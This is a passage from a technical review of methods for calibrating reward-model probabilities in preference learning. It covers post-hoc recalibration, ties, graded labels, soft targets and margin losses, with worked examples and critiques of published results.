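Farquhar and colleagues see little harm in using the weights to evaluate a finished model, because the network wasn't trained on the test labels and so can't have memorised them. A developer who doubts that weights will work in training can still use randomly retained pairs to measure calibration.

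### Recalibrating the finished model

An easier method is to leave the reward model as it is and correct its forecasts afterwards. Before filtering, the developer sets aside a small random sample of pairs and collects votes on them from the target judges. After training, the developer fits a curve to this sample that converts Δ into the share of votes. This requires no retraining and no record of how the filter worked.

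The most common curve has one parameter, a temperature T, and gives the forecast σ(Δ/T). With 1,000 votes, the standard error of the fitted temperature is about 7 percent on pairs where d is near 1 and about 32 percent on pairs where d is near 0.2, because rescaling a small difference barely changes the forecast. For fitting the curve, 1,000 pairs with one vote each are at least as useful as 100 pairs with ten votes each. Repeated votes are useful for checking whether pairs with the same Δ have similar splits.

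A single temperature would be enough to recalibrate the model if the filter multiplied every reward difference by the same factor, but with logistic noise the filter adds a nearly fixed amount to large differences. The table shows forecasts of how often the worse response wins when the threshold is 2, using one temperature that is right for close pairs and another that is right for pairs where one response is clearly better.

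| True difference d | True chance | No correction | T = 1.76 | T = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 41% | 45% | 43% |
| 1 | 27% | 15% | 27% | 21% |
| 3 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 35 |
| 6 | 1 in 404 | 1 in 2,929 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 405 |

The temperature that corrects close pairs makes the model underconfident about clear ones, and the temperature that corrects the clearest pairs leaves the others overconfident. The fitted temperature would be a compromise that depends on the mix of pairs in the sample. Adding a constant to Δ can't help, because swapping the two responses must flip the sign of the corrected difference.

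If the noise is logistic, a different curve with one parameter removes the whole distortion. It is the inverse of the function L that describes the filter's effect. With K = e^Δ, the corrected difference is

$$\hat d=\log\frac{(K-1)+\sqrt{(K-1)^2+4Ke^{2\tau}}}{2e^{\tau}}$$

At τ = 0 this equals Δ, and as τ grows it approaches Δ/2 for any fixed Δ. The developer can fit τ to the votes instead of deriving it from the judge's scale. The votes also allow a test that isn't possible with filtered data. If no τ fits both the close and the clear pairs, the noise isn't logistic or the filter isn't the only problem.

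### Fitting a monotone curve

A developer who doesn't want to assume a shape for the curve can require only that the forecast never falls as Δ rises. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) fits such a curve to sports results, alternating between estimating the players' strengths and estimating the curve that turns differences in strength into chances of winning. A finished reward model already provides the scores, so only the curve needs fitting.

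The algorithm sorts the pairs by Δ and merges neighbouring groups whose results are out of order. Suppose three groups of 100 votes each, in order of increasing Δ, favour the higher-scoring response 60, 57 and 70 percent of the time. The second figure is lower than the first, so the algorithm pools those two groups at 58.5 percent. The curve must also be symmetric, so that swapping the responses turns a forecast of 0.7 into 0.3.

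These curves are least reliable in the tails. If the group with the largest differences contains no reversals, the curve forecasts a reversal probability of zero, and one later reversal makes the log loss infinite. As calculated earlier, even 50 votes on pairs with d = 3 can contain no reversals. Yamasaki recommends evaluating such forecasts with squared error, which avoids the infinite loss but doesn't measure how rare reversals are. A developer who needs large differences to be accurate has to collect many votes on clear pairs or assume something about the shape of the tail.

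### What recalibration leaves uncorrected

A curve fitted to Δ can correct forecasts on average, but if lost coverage leads the model to give a close pair and a clear pair the same Δ, both will still get the same forecast. A single curve will also be wrong across different kinds of prompt if the filter stretched Δ by a different amount for each, as in the earlier example of an AI judge whose marks are noisier on poems than on arithmetic. Fitting a separate curve for each kind of prompt would require a separate sample of votes for each.

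A curved correction is also harder to use in policy training, which needs one reward per response. Suppose response A leads B by 4.7 in learned reward, and B leads C by the same amount. The inverse formula with τ = 2 reduces each of these differences to 3, but it reduces A's lead over C from 9.4 to 7.4, while a consistent set of scores would require 6. Dividing by a temperature keeps the differences consistent, but it has the same effect on the policy as changing the penalty β. The curve is therefore most useful where the developer needs the probability itself, for example to decide which pairs to send to a human.

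### Recalibrating judges instead of dropping them

Recalibration can also happen before reward model training, at the AI judges that supply the labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compares two ways to use a panel of judges: keeping only the most accurate few, or keeping all of them and calibrating their combined verdict on labelled pairs. The comparison covers four benchmarks and panels of 38 to 174 judges.

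In theory, keeping every judge can't make an ideal calibrated forecast worse, because the forecast can give no weight to useless judges. A judge who is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 70 percent of the time, since the forecast can reverse the first judge's verdicts. Li reports that dropping weak judges improved the log loss before calibration, but that after calibration the full panel beat the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks.

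But the reported losses are too low to accept at face value. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the full panel favoured the wrong answer 26 percent of the time before calibration, and its mean log loss afterwards was 0.016. Any forecast that favours the wrong answer has a log loss of at least 0.69, so at most 2.3 percent of the calibrated forecasts could have done so. A correction that treats the two positions alike can't change which answer the panel favours, so it couldn't have reduced the error rate this much. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer nearly always has the same label in the data, as in datasets stored as (chosen, rejected). Li's calibration formula includes a free constant that could have been fitted to that label. If so, the experiments don't show which panel gives better probabilities.

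Li's theory also concerns dropping judges, whereas a margin filter drops pairs. Dropping a weak judge loses some information about a pair that the forecast already covers, but dropping a pair removes the only evidence about that part of the data.

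## Keeping weak preferences as ties, graded labels or soft targets

A developer can avoid selecting on the margin by training on every pair and labeling each weak preference as a tie, a grade such as "slightly better", or a probability. Whether the model's predicted probabilities are calibrated then depends on how the loss uses these labels. Some popular losses stretch the reward scale about as much as filtering out the weak pairs does.

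### Ties as a third outcome

Preference datasets often contain hidden ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows a pair from UltraFeedback in which one response is labeled chosen and the other rejected, although GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. Training on this pair with an ordinary loss would increase the difference between their rewards.

Guo et al. and Chen et al. both add a tie outcome to DPO. In the Rao–Kupper version, the loss is −log σ(Δ − η) for a win and the negative log of the tie probability for a tie. The tie loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal (Δ = 0), so training on a tied pair pulls its two rewards together.

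Both groups set the tie threshold η by hand. Chen and colleagues chose 1.1, which implies that equally good responses tie half the time, and Guo and colleagues chose 0.5, which implies that they tie 24 percent of the time. The choice affects calibration because if the judges' real threshold is 0.5 and the developer sets it to 1.1, the model learns small reward differences as about 1.5 times their true size.

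Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered task performance. When they modelled ties as an explicit outcome, performance was about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. When preferences on a pair split evenly, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses, so tied pairs limit how far training moves the policy. The effect was strong in translation, where half the pairs were ties, and weaker in summarisation, where about 15 percent were.

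The tie outcome also reduced overconfidence on new tied pairs. In the earlier translation example, training on clear pairs alone gave reward differences with a standard deviation of 9.4. The Rao–Kupper version cut this to 1.4 and the Davidson version to 2.3. A difference of 1.4 still gives a forecast of 0.80, which is too confident for a pair that people would split evenly. But these ties came from BLEURT scores, and nobody checked how people would split on them.

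Guo and colleagues also tested their method on human votes from Chatbot Arena. When ties made up 17 percent of the training data, their method ranked 78.5 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.8 percent without ties. Ordinary DPO went from 77.5 to 76.3 percent. On UltraFeedback, their method often beat DPO even when the training data contained no ties. The tie outcome can't explain those gains, because without ties the loss reduces to −log σ(Δ − η), a margin loss.

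### Grades as probabilities

Annotators can often say how much better a response is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. They propose turning each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1 and training with

$$\mathcal{L}=-Z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

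The label Z is 1 when the first response clearly wins and 0.5 for a tie. The model learns the right probability if the average Z for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. To make this more likely, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer that response. Annotators may not be able to judge that. A tie with Z = 0.5 also has the same average effect as choosing the winner by coin toss, so it shrinks the learned reward difference if the judges follow the Rao–Kupper model.

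Their experiments come closer than most to measuring calibration. They treated an existing reward model's probabilities as the truth, then trained one reward model on those exact probabilities and another on win-or-loss labels sampled from them. Training on the exact probabilities gave better accuracy on RewardBench (82 against 77 percent for a small Llama model), but log loss against the true probabilities was almost the same, at 0.571 and 0.574. Binary labels didn't harm the forecasts much when the less favored response won as often as its probability implied.

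A second experiment varied the share of ties in 32,768 training pairs. Without ties, the Llama model had a log loss of 1.04 and a small Gemma model had 6.48, although both ranked more than 92 percent of test pairs correctly. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for every pair would have given a log loss of 0.69. With 25 percent ties, the models' losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60, respectively.

A lack of reversals may explain the extreme overconfidence. In the three-level labelling that Liu, Pan and colleagues describe, a pair with a true probability of 0.8 becomes a win 60 percent of the time and a tie 40 percent of the time, but never a loss. If a developer drops the ties, every remaining label for that pair favours the same response.

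### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate what the grades mean instead of assigning probabilities to them. They use the ordered logit model, a standard method for survey answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their data have seven grades, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to 3 (much better). In the symmetric version, three thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ separate the grades on each side of zero:

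$$P(\text{grade}\ge k)=\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_k),\qquad P(\text{grade}\le -k)=\sigma(-\Delta-\zeta_k)$$

The probability of a grade is the difference between two neighbouring values. For example, grade 2 has probability σ(Δ − ζ₂) − σ(Δ − ζ₃). The loss is the negative log of the probability of the annotator's grade, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the rewards.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and 1,000 annotators grade a pair with d = 1. From grade 3 down to grade −3, the model predicts 119, 258, 245, 195, 107, 58 and 18 labels. If a developer keeps only the two strongest grades on each side, 377 labels favour the first response and 76 the second. The probability of a first-response label among these is

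$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_2)}{\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_2)+\sigma(-\Delta-\zeta_2)}$$

This is the probability inside the corrected loss for truncated data, with τ = ζ₂. The ordered model therefore estimates, on the reward scale, the cut point that the filter would have imposed. A developer with only filtered labels must get τ from another source. The weaker grades also help test the shape of the noise, because seven grades give more information than the model needs to fit one reward difference and three thresholds.

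Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common shortcuts for graded labels. One multiplies the loss by the grade, another requires a larger reward gap for stronger grades, and the third assigns a fixed probability to each grade. The next table applies these and other treatments to the same 1,000 labels, assuming the reward model fits them perfectly. The correct forecast is 0.73.

| Treatment | Forecast |
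|---|---|
| Ordered logit | 0.73 |
| Drop ties, ignore grades | 0.77 |
| Drop ties, multiply the loss by 3, 2 or 1 | 0.80 |
| Keep only the two strongest grades | 0.83 |
| Drop ties, require a lead of 3, 2 or 1 | 0.94 |
| Targets of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, with 0.5 for ties | 0.65 |

Multiplying the loss by the grade makes the model overconfident because strong labels are more one-sided than weak ones. Requiring a lead is worse than filtering in this example, even though it keeps more labels.

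In real training, the symmetric ordered model had the best average score in 7 of 12 combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark. This is moderate evidence that it improves ranking, since Afsharrad and colleagues used one random seed throughout. They also call the model better calibrated because it made fewer mistakes than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench (282 against 433), with a smaller average reward difference on those mistakes (0.50 against 3.83). Those differences correspond to probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.98 for the wrong response. They report neither ECE nor a reliability diagram.

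The smaller mistakes may partly reflect a smaller reward scale. Once the model fits every training grade, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the rewards and thresholds together. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds to stop this, so the size of the penalty helps set the reward scale. Dividing the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would shrink its mistakes just as much without changing any ranking. Log loss on held-out human votes would show whether the new scale is right.

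They also fitted thresholds to finished reward models, which then predicted at most 49 percent of test labels to within one grade, compared with 73 percent for joint training. But they fitted those thresholds on the reward models' own training pairs, where memorisation had probably enlarged the reward differences, so the comparison doesn't show that recalibration on fresh pairs would fail.

### Soft targets from a margin

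A soft target replaces the label with a probability computed from the margin. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) average the reward differences from ten reward models and train a new one towards the sigmoid of the average. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, while the soft-target model's accuracy remained stable. A language model trained with the soft-target reward model was also compared with one trained with ordinary rewards. It won 69 percent of comparisons and lost 7 percent on harmlessness, and won 24 percent and lost 16 percent on helpfulness.

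These results don't show that the targets are correct probabilities. One of the paper's examples has an average gap of 9.16, which gives a target of 0.9999. But GPT-4 agreed with only 96 percent of the labels even where the gaps were largest. All ten models were trained on the same dataset, so averaging them can't remove the errors they share.

A soft target also needs to account for noise in the margin. In the earlier example, where reliability is one half, the expected true difference is half the margin and the remaining variance is 1. The last column averages σ(d) over this uncertainty.

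| Margin m | σ(m) | Calibrated target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The calibrated targets are right if the new model reproduces the scorer's errors. For instance, an existing reward model might overrate confident-sounding answers, and the new model would learn to do the same. But the new model can average out random variation between an AI judge's runs over similar pairs, so targets that already allow for this noise would shrink the reward difference too far. For a pair with d = 2 and a true probability of 0.88, the calibrated targets average only 0.69, while σ(m) averages 0.82.

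A developer can reduce this second problem by averaging the judge's ratings over several runs before converting the margin. Fitting the conversion still requires votes on unfiltered pairs, as recalibration does.

### Why margin losses stretch the scale

The target-margin loss, −log σ(Δ − μ), also keeps every pair, but it uses the margin to set a required reward lead, μ, instead of a probability. For example, "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tests values of μ from 0 for the weakest preference grade to 3 for the strongest.

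Suppose μ is the same for every label, and judges prefer the first response with probability σ(d). The average loss for the pair is

$$-\sigma(d)\log\sigma(\Delta-\mu)-\sigma(-d)\log\sigma(-\Delta-\mu)$$

Setting its slope with respect to Δ to zero gives

$$d=\log\frac{1+e^{\Delta-\mu}}{1+e^{-\Delta-\mu}}$$

When Δ is near zero, the right-hand side is approximately 2Δ/(1 + e^μ), so the best Δ is about d(1 + e^μ)/2. When Δ is large, the numerator is close to e^{Δ−μ} and the denominator is close to 1, so the best Δ is about d + μ. With μ = 1, the loss multiplies close differences by 1.86 and adds about 1 to large ones. With μ = 3, it would multiply close differences by 10.5.

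| True chance that the better response wins | Learned with μ = 1 | Learned after a filter with τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.991 |

Keeping the weak pairs therefore isn't enough to ensure calibration. If μ is fixed, a developer can undo the stretch afterwards by putting the learned Δ into the formula for d and forecasting σ(d). This formula doesn't work when μ varies by label.

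*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger to set adaptive margins. If an annotator prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, and the model currently scores C above D by 1.5, training uses 1.5 as the required lead of A over B.

Because the required lead is calculated from the model's own rewards, when one reward difference grows, the next can grow too. Chittepu and colleagues found that an unrestricted version could make the loss explode, so they cap the lead and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model. One version ranked about 8 percentage points more UltraFeedback test pairs correctly than the best baseline, and another produced better responses. They also report higher correlations with UltraFeedback's score gaps, but doubling every reward difference wouldn't change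 a correlation, so it can't be used to detect a stretched scale.

### The cost of weak labels

Genuine disagreement on close pairs is useful for calibration, because a vote on an evenly split pair gives about 5.5 times as much information about the reward difference d as a vote on a pair with d = 3. But careless votes harm calibration. If a fifth of annotators click at random, a 73/27 split becomes 68/32, and keeping more pairs doesn't remove this error.

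Ties can also displace more useful training data. Guo and colleagues kept the dataset at 20,000 pairs while raising the share of ties from 0 to 30 percent. Their Mistral model's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 6.74 to 6.24. Their Llama 3 model scored best with 20 percent ties. A developer who already has the weak pairs can add them without removing clear ones, so displacement matters mainly when the budget for labels or training is fixed.

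Graded labels need annotators who use the scale consistently. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who agree on the better response may still score it inconsistently, so they ask for comparisons instead. Afsharrad and colleagues simulated mild inconsistency by moving every training label up or down one grade at random. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6 percent with the shifted labels and 84.3 percent with the originals. Ranking seems robust to such errors, but the test doesn't show whether the reward differences kept the right size.

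Judges also disagree about what counts as a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models which pairs in HH-RLHF contained equally good responses. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 identified 847 ties and Qwen2 identified 3,553, so a tie threshold that suits one judge may be badly wrong for another.

A tie label can mean several things even when it is used consistently. The two answers may be equally good, the annotator may not care about the difference, or the developer may have merged opposing votes into a tie. If half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, 0.5 is the right forecast, as it is when everyone finds the responses equal. But when Δ = 0, the ordered model in the earlier example assigns a probability of only about 5 percent to each of the strongest grades. Fitting it to a dataset with many contested pairs would pull its outer thresholds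 inwards and could distort the reward scale for other pairs. Developers can find the contested pairs if they keep each annotator's grade instead of merging the grades into a tie.
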